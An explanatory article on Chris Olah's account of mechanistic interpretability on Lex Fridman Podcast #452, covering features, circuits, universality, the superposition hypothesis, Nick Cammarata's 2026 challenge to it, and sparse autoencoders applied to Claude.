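# Chris Olah on interpretability in Lex Fridman Podcast #452

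## What is Olah trying to explain, and what work led to the interview?

Chris Olah is a machine learning researcher and a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. He works on mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to work out the algorithms a trained neural network runs from the numbers inside it. In November 2024 he explained the field and assessed its progress on episode 452 of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a long-form interview show. The other two guests were Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character. Olah's segment came last and took a little under an hour, from 4:17:45 to 5:14:26 in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. The outline on the episode page, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Dario Amodei*, puts his start about seven minutes later.

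In his hour on the podcast, Olah mentions his past work only in passing. He refers to an early project on networks that map two-dimensional spaces to two-dimensional spaces, "maybe five years" spent partly on a single image-recognition network called InceptionV1, and a study of a model called CLIP while he was at OpenAI. He gave a fuller account of his career in 2021, in two interviews with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice.

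### From Google Brain to Anthropic

Olah gave a talk at Google, and the company hired him as an intern at Google Brain, which was then a research group of about 30 people. He stayed an intern for two years, as he recalled in 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*. He spent most of his time trying to find out what was going on inside neural networks, which very few people were doing.

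In 2015 Olah's colleague Alex Mordvintsev found that he could gradually adjust an image until the neurons in a chosen layer of a network responded as strongly as possible. The resulting pictures, known as DeepDream, were psychedelic and full of slug-like dogs, and they spread far beyond the research world. Olah later compared DeepDream to a warped piece of glass picked up before the invention of the microscope. The glass magnified parts of the picture, but the people holding it did not yet understand what they had. Olah and his collaborators, also building on other people's work, developed the technique into feature visualization, which produces an image showing what a given neuron responds to.

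Many of the approaches Olah tried failed, including the two-dimensional project. When a network maps a plane to a plane, a researcher can draw the plane and watch the network bend it. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said that this approach does not scale beyond the most trivial systems. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he explained that the volume of a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, and real networks have thousands. Compressing a network's activity into a few dimensions did not work well for him either. He settled on what he described to 80,000 Hours as an "almost stupidly simple approach" of finding out what each neuron does, then how the neurons connect.

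In the same years Olah co-founded Distill, which his website describes as "a scientific journal focused on outstanding communication." He meant it to remedy what he called research debt, the accumulation of ideas that scientists leave badly explained. He then moved to OpenAI and founded its Clarity team, where he and his colleagues developed the approach he was still defending in 2024. Olah began tracing neurons through their weights in 2018, Gabriel Goh found the first recurring patterns, Nick Cammarata mapped much larger structures, and Ludwig Schubert analyzed an odd family of neurons discussed below. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) introduced the approach to the public in Distill.

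Olah left OpenAI in December 2020 and helped start Anthropic, where his research moved from image networks to language models. Amodei said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that one of the company's early teams worked on interpretability for three or four years without any commercial application.

### Reading a program that nobody wrote

A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron outputs one number, its activation, which it computes from the activations in the layer before. In a network like InceptionV1 the rule is

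activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where each x is the activation of an earlier neuron, each w is a weight (the strength of one connection) and b is a constant. A positive weight lets the earlier neuron excite the later one, and a negative weight inhibits it. If the sum comes out below zero, the neuron outputs nothing.

Activations change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training. Gradient descent sets the weights during training, so engineers don't choose any of them. A program runs the network on examples, measures how wrong its answers are, shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

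Olah opened the interview by saying of neural networks that "we don't program, we don't make them, we grow them." Engineers design the architecture, which he compared to a scaffold, and the training objective, which he compared to the light that a plant grows toward. The resulting network can translate text or write an essay, though nobody knows how to directly write a program that does those things. Olah is trying to explain how the network does them.

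Olah also explains the goal by comparing a neural network to a compiled program. A programmer writes readable source code, and a compiler turns it into a binary, which a machine can run but a person can hardly follow. In his comparison, the weights are the binary and the activations are the memory it works on. An instruction to add two memory cells is meaningless to a reader who does not know what the cells hold, and a weight is equally hard to interpret without knowing what the neurons it connects respond to. The neurons therefore have to be understood first. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a set of slides Olah made in 2020, illustrates this with a few lines of mock code in which variables such as is_line, is_wheel and is_car are each set equal to a row of question marks. The first step was to understand all the neurons correctly, and the second was to understand the weights between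 them. Olah described these steps as "not at all easy".

By this standard, saliency maps were a disappointment. A saliency map highlights the regions of an image that mattered most to a network's label, such as "dog". Olah told 80,000 Hours that it is hard even to ask rigorously which regions mattered, because the functions involved are so nonlinear. Even if the method works, the viewer learns that the dog's ears mattered but not what the network computed from them. Olah said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he and his colleagues began using the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" partly to distinguish their work from this kind of research. He added that the phrase has since become an umbrella term for a wide variety of work.

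Olah said the field is also marked by the attitude that gradient descent is smarter than you. In his view, people train networks because they could not write the solution themselves, so they have little reason to expect that they can guess it in advance. It is better to study what is there from the bottom up than to search for a list of expected parts. He learned this from CLIP, a model in which about 5 percent of the last layer turned out to deal with geography. He told 80,000 Hours that he would not have guessed it "in a hundred years."

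### Features and circuits

InceptionV1 was state of the art in 2015 and was long obsolete by the time of the interview. It has about 10,000 neurons, few enough for people to look at them one by one. Many have no obvious meaning, but others respond quite cleanly to curves, car wheels, floppy ears, or dogs with long snouts facing left.

Such labels need evidence, because a neuron that responds to curves in a few pictures might respond to something else in others. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that the neurons they called curve detectors do detect curves. When they synthesized images to activate these neurons as strongly as possible, they got curves. The photographs that activated the neurons most also contained curves at the expected angle. When they rotated those photographs, one neuron gradually stopped responding and the neuron for the next angle started. The positive weights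 connecting an early, crude curve detector to a later, better one form the shape of a curve. In the hardest test, the team rebuilt the detectors by setting all the weights by hand according to its own account of the algorithm, and the copy behaved much like the original. They still allowed that the neurons might respond to something else in rare cases.

On the podcast, Olah used the example of a car to explain circuits. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cars, and its strongest connections lead back to a window detector, a wheel detector and a car-body detector in the previous layer. The network applies the same neurons at every place in an image, so the link between two neurons is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. Windows contribute to the car neuron's response in the upper part of the grid, wheels in the lower part, and the chrome of the body nearly everywhere,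 especially low down. Olah read this algorithm from the network's weights and called it a "very simple, crude recipe" for a car.

A circuit is a set of features joined by weights that together carry out a computation. A feature is a concept that the network represents through one neuron or a combination of several. The term is needed because a concept doesn't always have its own neuron. In the layer after the car neuron, Olah and colleagues found no pure car neuron. The information about cars was spread across several neurons that mainly respond to dogs, an arrangement they called superposition.

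Some circuits do more than combine parts. To recognize dogs' heads, InceptionV1 has one pathway for heads facing left and another for heads facing right. The two inhibit each other at each stage, which sharpens the contrast, and at the end another set of neurons responds to heads facing either way. The network could have just detected fur, eyes and a snout in any arrangement, and the team was somewhat surprised that gradient descent had found the more orderly solution.

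But in 2021 Olah told 80,000 Hours that the largest circuit anyone had understood carefully had about 50,000 parameters (the network's adjustable numbers, mostly weights). The largest language models already had hundreds of billions.

### Do the same features form everywhere?

*Zoom In* makes three central claims and labels them speculative. The first two concern features and circuits. The third, universality, is that analogous features and circuits form in different networks. Olah and his colleagues modeled the three claims on those the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, and they noted that Schwann's third claim turned out to be badly wrong.

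If universality holds in a strong form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and use it across models. If it is mostly false, they would have to pick a few important models, study each from scratch, and hope that companies stop replacing them every year.

The evidence in 2020 was thin, and Olah and colleagues called it "anecdotal". They had found two low-level features, curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, in four image networks of different design. A high-low frequency detector is a neuron that responds to fine texture on one side of its patch of the image and smoothness on the other, as at the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. The team had also seen low-level features recur in networks trained on pictures of places instead of the usual mix of objects and animals. They raised an objection to their own case. A fur-texture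 detector in one network and a dog-body detector in another would fire on many of the same pictures, so a careless comparison would count them as the same feature.

By 2024 Olah was putting it more strongly, telling the Lex Fridman Podcast, "You can look at every vision model, and you'll find curve detectors." He also described features that artificial networks share with animals. Neuroscientists have long studied Gabor filters, which detect stripes at a particular angle and also form in the early layers of vision networks. Curve detectors exist in monkeys too. High-low frequency detectors, he said, were found first in artificial networks and later in "rats or mice".

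The last case is the most interesting because the feature was found in artificial networks first. *Zoom In* had said in 2020 that if artificial networks could predict a feature that biologists then found, it would be extremely strong evidence for universality, and had named high-low frequency detectors as a candidate. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) is probably the follow-up Olah had in mind, though it appeared in a journal more than a year after the interview. The two-part receptive field in the title would fit, as would the author list, which includes Sophia Sanborn, whom Olah's team had thanked in 2020 for discussions about neuroscience. But Olah did not name the study, so the identification is a guess.

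Olah also compares artificial networks to brains using neurons from CLIP, a model OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. In its late layers, he and his colleagues found neurons far more abstract than any in InceptionV1. A Spider-Man neuron responds to photographs and drawings of the character and to pictures of his written name. A neuron for yellow responds to the color and to the written words "lemon" and "banana". Neuroscientists had reported something similar in people, most famously a cell that responds to the actress Halle Berry in pictures and in print. Every network the team looked at had a neuron for Donald Trump, and some also had neurons for Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton.

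These neurons respond to text, which led to a prediction that anyone could check. When a note reading "iPod" is stuck on an apple, the model labels the apple an iPod. Olah thought some people overrated this as a safety problem. He valued the prediction because researchers can fool themselves about what they have found inside a network, and correctly predicting behavior makes that less likely.

Olah suggested that the same things form again and again because some ways of dividing up the world are natural. In his view, a line is the simplest way to make sense of a room, and "dog" is a real category, not just a quirk of human thought, so different systems arrive at both. He called this "wild speculation" and said he knew nothing about neuroscience.

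Research since then has tested a broader, related idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as networks grow, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that much of the apparent convergence came from how similarity was measured. Common similarity scores rise with the width of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. For two unrelated sets of activations of widths d₁ and d₂, measured on n inputs and standardized, the quantity underlying many of these scores has an expected value of d₁d₂/(n − 1) rather than the desired zero. Depth adds a second bias because researchers often report the best match across all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs that could score highly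 by chance.

To correct for both, they shuffled the data so that the two networks' responses no longer belonged to the same inputs, recomputed the scores many times, and counted only similarity beyond what shuffled data produce. The convergence in overall geometry largely disappeared. Networks trained on different kinds of data still tend to place the same items close together, but not at the same distances.

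*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) raises a different doubt, based on language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. On one standard similarity score, untrained models with random weights resembled each other more (0.864) than trained ones did (0.612). Models that have learned nothing cannot have converged on the structure of the world, so much of the resemblance must come from shared architecture. According to Gröger and colleagues, model width also inflates this type of score, so some of the 0.864 may be an artifact. The trained models did share some structure, mostly in the layers that process the input, but they reasoned from that input differently.

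These scores don't overturn the curve detectors, because they compare whole layers, and two networks can differ in overall geometry while both contain a neuron for curves. The claim about particular features needs its own tests, and the evidence there is mixed. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025), a paper on networks that process molecules, cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that sparse autoencoders, the tool that later replaced the inspection of single neurons, can extract entirely different features from the same data when only the random starting point changes. In the early layers of the network it studied, more than 80 percent of the features from a small autoencoder reappeared almost unchanged in a larger one. But this compares two readings of a single network, which is a much easier test than comparing two networks.

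The results do agree on where features are most likely to recur across models. Olah told 80,000 Hours in 2021 that image networks trained on different data share their early features but diverge in later layers, where one has neurons for dogs and another has neurons for the angle from which one sees a building. The language-model result is similar, so recurrence looks solid near the input and doubtful in later layers. This is a problem because the features that matter most for safety are the abstract ones in those later layers.

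*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring from models' convergence that they have found one underlying reality, since they might converge only on a statistical summary of similar data. Olah's remark that "dog" is a natural category in the universe is open to this objection. His more careful version, that lines and dogs are the most economical way to describe images, mostly avoids it because it is a claim about good compression and doesn't depend on a metaphysical one.

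### Safety and beauty

Fridman reminded Olah that he had written of two goals for this research, safety and beauty. The safety argument starts from the limits of testing. Olah told 80,000 Hours that tests cover only the situations somebody thought of, and that he worried about the rest, including a model that behaves well for the wrong reasons. CLIP, for example, had a neuron for almost every trait that US law protects from discrimination, including pregnancy, and one for parenthood. Researchers checking for bias by race and gender would not have thought to check for bias against parents. Olah conceded at the time that he knew of no case in which such a discovery had made a system better.

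Olah spent more time on the beauty of neural networks on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He thinks they contain structure comparable in richness to what evolution has produced, and that most people never look at it because looking is hard. Some people find networks disappointing, he said, because they seem to involve only simple rules and a lot of engineering, with no deep ideas. He compared this to complaining that evolution is boring, when evolution is also a simple rule and produced every ecosystem on Earth.

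One of the two motives could be satisfied without the other. In 2021 Olah described to 80,000 Hours a future in which AI systems are safe and people live happily among them, but no longer understand the world they live in. He thought this would be "kind of sad".

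## Why did Olah believe in superposition, and does the evidence still support it?

Olah called the linear representation hypothesis the core hypothesis behind his account of features and circuits. The activations in one layer of a network are a list of d numbers, which marks a point in d-dimensional space. According to the hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in that space, and a point further along that direction means more of the feature. For example, the more strongly a car feature fires, the higher the model's confidence that a car is present.

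Olah's example on the podcast was Word2Vec, a system by Tomas Mikolov and colleagues that turns each word into a vector, called an embedding. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". This works if "king" is roughly the sum of a royalty direction and a male direction, because the subtraction then removes the male part and leaves the royalty part. Similarly, sushi minus Japan plus Italy gives pizza. For Olah, the important property is addition, which lets a model change the country while still representing a food.

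Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a paper Olah co-wrote, call a representation linear when the activation vector has the form

x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + xₙWₙ

where xᵢ is the strength of feature i and Wᵢ is its direction. Deciding whether a picture contains a car can still take a very nonlinear computation. Only the step from the strengths of the features to the activations has to be linear.

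As an example of a nonlinear representation, Olah imagined a neuron whose output means one thing between 1 and 2 and something different between 3 and 4. This output would be hard for the next layer to use because a weight only multiplies it, so a later neuron receives twice as much from an output of 3 as from an output of 1.5. For the later neuron to respond only to the lower range, the network would need extra neurons to cancel the signal from the upper one. Olah thought networks could do this in principle, but inefficiently.

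Olah said everything he had seen was consistent with the hypothesis, though he mentioned two possible exceptions. Some researchers had reported features that occupy several dimensions. For example, a model might place the days of the week around a circle. Olah still counted these features as linear, which makes the hypothesis harder to refute. Other papers suggested that very small models use nonlinear representations, and he thought that question was still unsettled.

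Olah used an analogy from his colleague Tom Henighan, a former physicist, to defend building on a hypothesis that might be false. People once believed heat was a substance called caloric that flowed from hot objects into cold ones. They were wrong, but it is hard to design an experiment that disproves caloric, and Olah said believers in it developed the original combustion engines. He thinks society benefits when some people assume a hypothesis and push it as far as it will go, almost irrationally. Either they learn something, or everyone else finds out that somebody tried hard and it didn't work.

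### More concepts than dimensions

Storing features in perpendicular directions is safest because changing one doesn't affect the others. But a space with 500 dimensions, a plausible size for a word embedding, can have only 500 mutually perpendicular directions. Olah doubted that Italy would be among the 500 most important concepts in English, since singular, plural, noun, verb and many others would come first. Yet the arithmetic with sushi and pizza suggests that the model represents Italy.

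This argument assumes, perhaps wrongly, that Italy needs its own direction. The model might instead assemble it from other features, such as "country" and "Mediterranean", just as "king" combines royalty and maleness. Five hundred features can combine to represent far more than 500 words, so the argument depends on the number of underlying features, not the number of words.

Olah had another reason to suspect that networks have too few neurons to give each feature its own. Many neurons in InceptionV1 are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Even neurons that seem to detect a single thing are less specific when they fire weakly. A curve detector firing at 5 percent of its maximum, for example, is mostly responding to something other than curves, which Olah said could be noise or another feature that the neuron represents.

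Polysemantic neurons make it hard to read circuits from weights. If two connected neurons each respond to three things, the weight between them could reflect nine different interactions. Olah also had a deeper reason for wanting neurons or features with one meaning. Nobody can examine every combination of activations in a high-dimensional space, so researchers have to split it into parts they can think about independently.

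Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, offered an explanation. Squeezing a long list of numbers into a shorter one normally destroys information, but one can often recover the long list if it is sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero. Concepts are also sparse, since most sentences mention neither Japan nor Italy. A network could therefore give each concept a direction and let the directions overlap slightly, with few errors as a result. This idea is called the superposition hypothesis. It would explain polysemantic neurons, because a layer that represents more concepts than it has neurons must use some neurons for several concepts.

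The smallest interesting case has three features in two dimensions. Their directions have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart. The cosine of 120 degrees is −½, so each active feature adds 1 to the projection onto its own direction and subtracts ½ from each of the other two. To read out the features, the network computes the three projections and sets negative values to zero.

| Active features (strength 1) | Projections | Readout |
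|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If only one feature is on, the network recovers it exactly. If two are on, it recovers each at half strength, and if all three are on, they cancel out. Whether storing all three is worthwhile therefore depends on how often they are on together. Suppose each feature is either fully on or off, independently of the others. If each is on in 1 input out of 100, the average squared error is about 65 times smaller than if the network stored two features perpendicularly and dropped the third. If each is on half the time, dropping the third works better.

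The bargain improves enormously in high dimensions, where random directions are almost perpendicular. The probability that the cosine between two of them exceeds ε in size is at most about 2·exp(−dε²/2). Among N directions there are about N²/2 pairs, so one can expect less than one bad pair until N reaches roughly

N ≈ exp(dε²/4)

With ε = 0.3, which allows angles as small as about 73 degrees, 500 dimensions have room for about 77,000 directions, and 1,000 dimensions for about 6 billion.

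But a network could not use all of these directions at once. Each active feature adds a little noise to the readout of every other feature. With k random features active at strength 1 in d dimensions, the noise is typically about √(k/d). In 500 dimensions, 5 active features produce noise of about 0.1, and 50 produce about 0.3. Olah mentioned that the number of parameters also limits how many features a network can have, because it needs weights to connect them. He guessed that the number of directions that can fit was probably not the limiting factor.

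### From toy models to a hidden larger network

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training would find such arrangements on its own. They generated artificial inputs x made of n features. Each feature was zero with probability S and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. A tiny network had to compress the n values into m numbers, h, and then reconstruct them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

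Each column of W is the direction of one feature, b is a learned constant for each feature, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training penalized squared errors more heavily for some features than for others.

One experiment used 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. Without the ReLU, the network always stored the five most important features and ignored the rest. The ReLU network did the same when every feature was always present. As the team made the features sparser, the ReLU network began to store extra features in overlapping directions, starting with the less important ones. At first it arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions along the same line, which works unless both features are active together. With greater sparsity, other geometric patterns appeared. A run with 80 features and 20 dimensions gave similar results.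 A negative bias b let the network discard small amounts of interference.

The team also found that small networks could compute the absolute values of features held in superposition, so overlapping directions can support some computation as well as storage. These results show that superposition can occur. But the researchers supplied the sparse features themselves and wrote that it was "very unclear" what carried over to real networks.

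"Toy Models of Superposition" proposed that real networks might be noisily simulating much larger, sparser ones. Olah gave the strongest version of this idea on the podcast. He described an "upstairs model" in which every neuron has a clear meaning and few neurons connect to each other, and suggested that the network researchers observe is only its shadow. Training would then be a search through sparse networks for one that can be folded down to a size that suits a graphics chip. Olah thought this might explain why attempts to design sparse networks directly hadn't worked very well, since ordinary training was already doing this search more efficiently. He also took the success of sparse autoencoders, which try to recover the larger model, as some confirmation of the idea.

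### Cammarata's change of mind

Olah's example from a real network was InceptionV1, which represents cars among its dog neurons. He suggested on the podcast that the network had little more work to do on cars at that point and was storing the information away.

In October 2026, Olah's former co-author Nick Cammarata, who now works at the AI startup Goodfire, rejected this reading in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He recalled that he and Olah found the circuit in 2019 and thought the car was being stored in the dog neurons for later neurons to retrieve. But no later neuron reads that combination. Cammarata thinks the circuit shows ordinary generalization and composition. He never saw another circuit of this kind, and to his knowledge nobody has published one.

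He also reinterpreted the best-known polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now says it responds to a V shape found in both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting.

Cammarata's most direct challenge to superposition comes from retraining the whole network. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret, which he blames on weak tools and an architecture that made the later layers overflow. He kept the size and training data the same but added improvements that engineers had since developed to help deep layers learn. By his count, 99 to 100 percent of the last-layer neurons were then easy to interpret.

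He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were the explanation, the small networks should have combined unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Instead, they used broader concepts. One neuron represented many kinds of car, and in larger networks it was replaced by neurons for particular kinds.

Neurons in language models had looked harder to interpret than those in image models. In 2023 Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a small language model for interpretability on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. His preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, is far more favorable. Neurons in such models can output negative as well as positive numbers, so the audit counts each neuron's positive and negative sides,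 or poles, separately. About 90 percent of the poles had one main job, often with minor related ones, and about 7 percent had two related jobs. Another 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that the figures depend on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single thing.

He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns one thing and then branches out from it. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the finished neuron could easily call its meanings unrelated. Things that share a neuron through recursive generalization have a common history, whereas under superposition they are a nearly arbitrary selection. That history also explains the weak activations that puzzled Olah. For instance, a neuron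 for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

Anyone who looks hard enough can find a link between almost any two things, so an explanation of this kind needs evidence beyond a plausible story. Cammarata has some. He retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture and followed the hardest neurons to interpret that he could find, and during training they came to respond to related things as well. But he calls the essay a working hypothesis, and its percentages depend on human judgments of what is related.

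If he is right about neurons, researchers can study them without first unfolding the network, and there is much less reason for Olah's upstairs model. Superposition in neurons would then resemble caloric, the supposed heat fluid that turned out not to exist, more closely than Olah intended.

The critics in MIT Technology Review's report doubted that the work supported such broad conclusions. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that made the underlying problems no easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture of interpretability. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that the essay gives the public too optimistic a view of a field in which researchers can explain less than 0.01 percent of what happens inside the best models.

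Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 percent can both be right, because researchers can know what most neurons respond to without knowing much about how they produce an answer together. Cammarata conceded that some readers had taken his claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. Olah appears not to have replied publicly by early December 2026.

### The first tests on language models

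Potts's complaint is weaker since the technical companion to the essay came out in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-wrote, examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token (a word or part of one) to a few of its many blocks of neurons, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, by only 2.9 percent. This is evidence against the idea that weak activations carry much hidden information.

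Most neurons had either one role or one that mattered far more than the rest. The team then had AI agents describe neurons and tested the descriptions. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This test was lenient because most random text has nothing to do with any given neuron. In a harder test, new text written to activate the neurons made them fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues still concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

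In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work done in a fellowship program at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" in response to both a question about password-cracking software, for the program John the Ripper, and a question about the Gospels, for the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic if one considers only what makes it fire. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

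Even if each neuron had one meaning, there would still be a lot of neurons to understand. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), the first LessWrong post by a little-known group, applied Goodfire's 2.9 percent limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needed for each token fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The group also pointed out that Goodfire had left one always-active expert untouched. With that expert included, Goodfire's model was keeping about 18 percent of its active neurons, compared with the 7.8 percent that the headline result implies. The group's test does not show whether each neuron has one meaning.

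### Why embeddings are a separate case

Olah's argument about 500 dimensions was about embeddings, so clean neurons do not refute it. Elhage and colleagues explained the difference in 2022. A neuron applies a nonlinear function to its own sum, which makes features more likely to line up with individual neurons. An embedding has no such function, so rotating all of its axes and adjusting the next layer's weights to match would produce a network that behaves identically. There is therefore no reason to expect any single axis to mean something.

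The same reasoning applies to a language model's residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer adds its results to and passes on to the next. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the stream but not in the neurons. Linsefors thinks superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that the benefit probably wouldn't justify correcting the errors. The stream also needs compression much more than the neurons do. Linsefors cites one empirical result, that a Goodfire method for splitting a model's weights into working parts found fewer active parts than neurons.

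Cammarata's findings may even strengthen the case for superposition in the stream. The neurons in every layer write to it, each along its own direction, and a large model has many times more neurons than the stream has dimensions, so those directions cannot all be perpendicular. If nearly every neuron also has a distinct job, the stream seems to carry more meanings than it has dimensions, which is how Elhage and colleagues define superposition. Like the argument about Italy, this inference could fail if the neurons' outputs are mixtures of a smaller set of ingredients, because a few thousand dimensions might then be enough.

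## What did sparse autoencoders show, and what did they fail to show?

Olah told the Lex Fridman Podcast that, for a while, he expected his research to end in an explanation of why interpretability was intractable. He thought the reason would be superposition, because separating the overlapping concepts might have been hopeless. Instead, he said, "a very natural simple technique just works." He thought a very significant part of the research risk was now gone, though he added that the work "might still very well fail."

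A sparse autoencoder is a computationally efficient way to do dictionary learning. Given a large collection of vectors, dictionary learning finds a list of directions, called the dictionary, so that a sum of just a few of them comes close to any vector in the collection. In the 1990s, Olshausen and Field used the idea to explain how cells in the visual cortex respond.

### From activations to features and back

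Researchers run a model on a large amount of text and record the activations in one layer, which gives a vector x for each token. The autoencoder is a separate network that works in two steps. Its encoder turns x into a much longer list of numbers, one for each candidate feature:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i, eᵢ is a list of learned weights and bᵢ is a learned constant. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from the features:

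x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each dᵢ is the direction of one feature, c is another learned constant, and n is usually many times the number of dimensions in x. Training adjusts all the learned numbers to make this loss as small as possible on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + fₙ‖dₙ‖)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. Minimizing it alone isn't enough, because with more features than dimensions there are infinitely many ways to reconstruct x exactly, and most of them are meaningless. The second term penalizes feature activity, with a weight λ that the researchers choose, so training favors solutions that use few features at a time. The penalty includes the factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of each direction, because otherwise training could make the penalty almost zero by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to compensate.

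The earlier example of three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane shows why the penalty can pick out the right directions. Suppose only one feature is ever active, at strength 1. A dictionary containing the three true directions can rebuild any of these vectors with a penalty of λ. A dictionary of horizontal and vertical directions can also rebuild them exactly, but two of the three require ½ of one direction and √3/2 of the other, for a penalty of about 1.37λ. Training therefore favors the true directions, even though nobody specified them.

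The penalty also distorts the autoencoder's estimates of feature strength. If a single feature has true strength a and estimated strength f, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2. The autoencoder therefore drops any feature weaker than λ/2 and underestimates the rest, a problem known as shrinkage.

### One layer, then Claude

Olah and his colleagues at Anthropic had first tried to avoid the problem by training language models without superposition. Even when only one neuron could be active at a time, neurons still had several meanings. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explains why with an example of four equally common features, each of which predicts a different next token, and a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires for one feature, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss falls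 to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training to reduce loss therefore favors a neuron with two meanings, so polysemantic neurons alone don't prove superposition.

The team then tried sparse autoencoders on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, a minimal version of the design behind modern language models. It used 8 billion recorded activation vectors to train dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and studied one with 4,096 features most closely. The team didn't use more powerful dictionary learning algorithms because it worried that they might recover features that the model itself could not access.

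One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 percent of the training text but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature was active. At high activations the share was 98 percent, and at the lowest it was 25 percent. No neuron matched the feature, and the closest one responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, and forcing it on made the model produce them. A Hebrew feature behaved similarly.

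The dictionary of 512 features had one feature for Base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary letters and digits. The dictionary of 4,096 had three, a pattern Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. One fired mostly on letters and another on digits. The third puzzled the team until they decoded the strings it fired on and found readable text. This third feature illustrates Olah's case for not deciding in advance what to look for, since hardly anybody would have searched for it.

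To see whether such features were typical, one author rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, as mentioned earlier, and the median feature scored 12. The author considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. Working from written descriptions, Claude identified the tokens a feature made more likely with 74 percent accuracy, compared with 58 percent for neurons and 50 percent for guessing. The contrast may not hold in larger models, given Cammarata's later audit of their neurons.

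The team also trained a second transformer from a different random start and trained a separate dictionary for it. The typical feature had a counterpart in the other model with a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Bricken and colleagues called this the most minimal version of universality one could hope for, because the two models shared a design and a dataset.

On the podcast, Olah credited Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues with very similar results at around the same time, published in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). He thought their paper had already eased the worry that the method worked only because one-layer models are unusual.

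Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, addressed that worry by applying the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the model. Fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token, and together they accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. But about 65 percent of the features in the largest autoencoder never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

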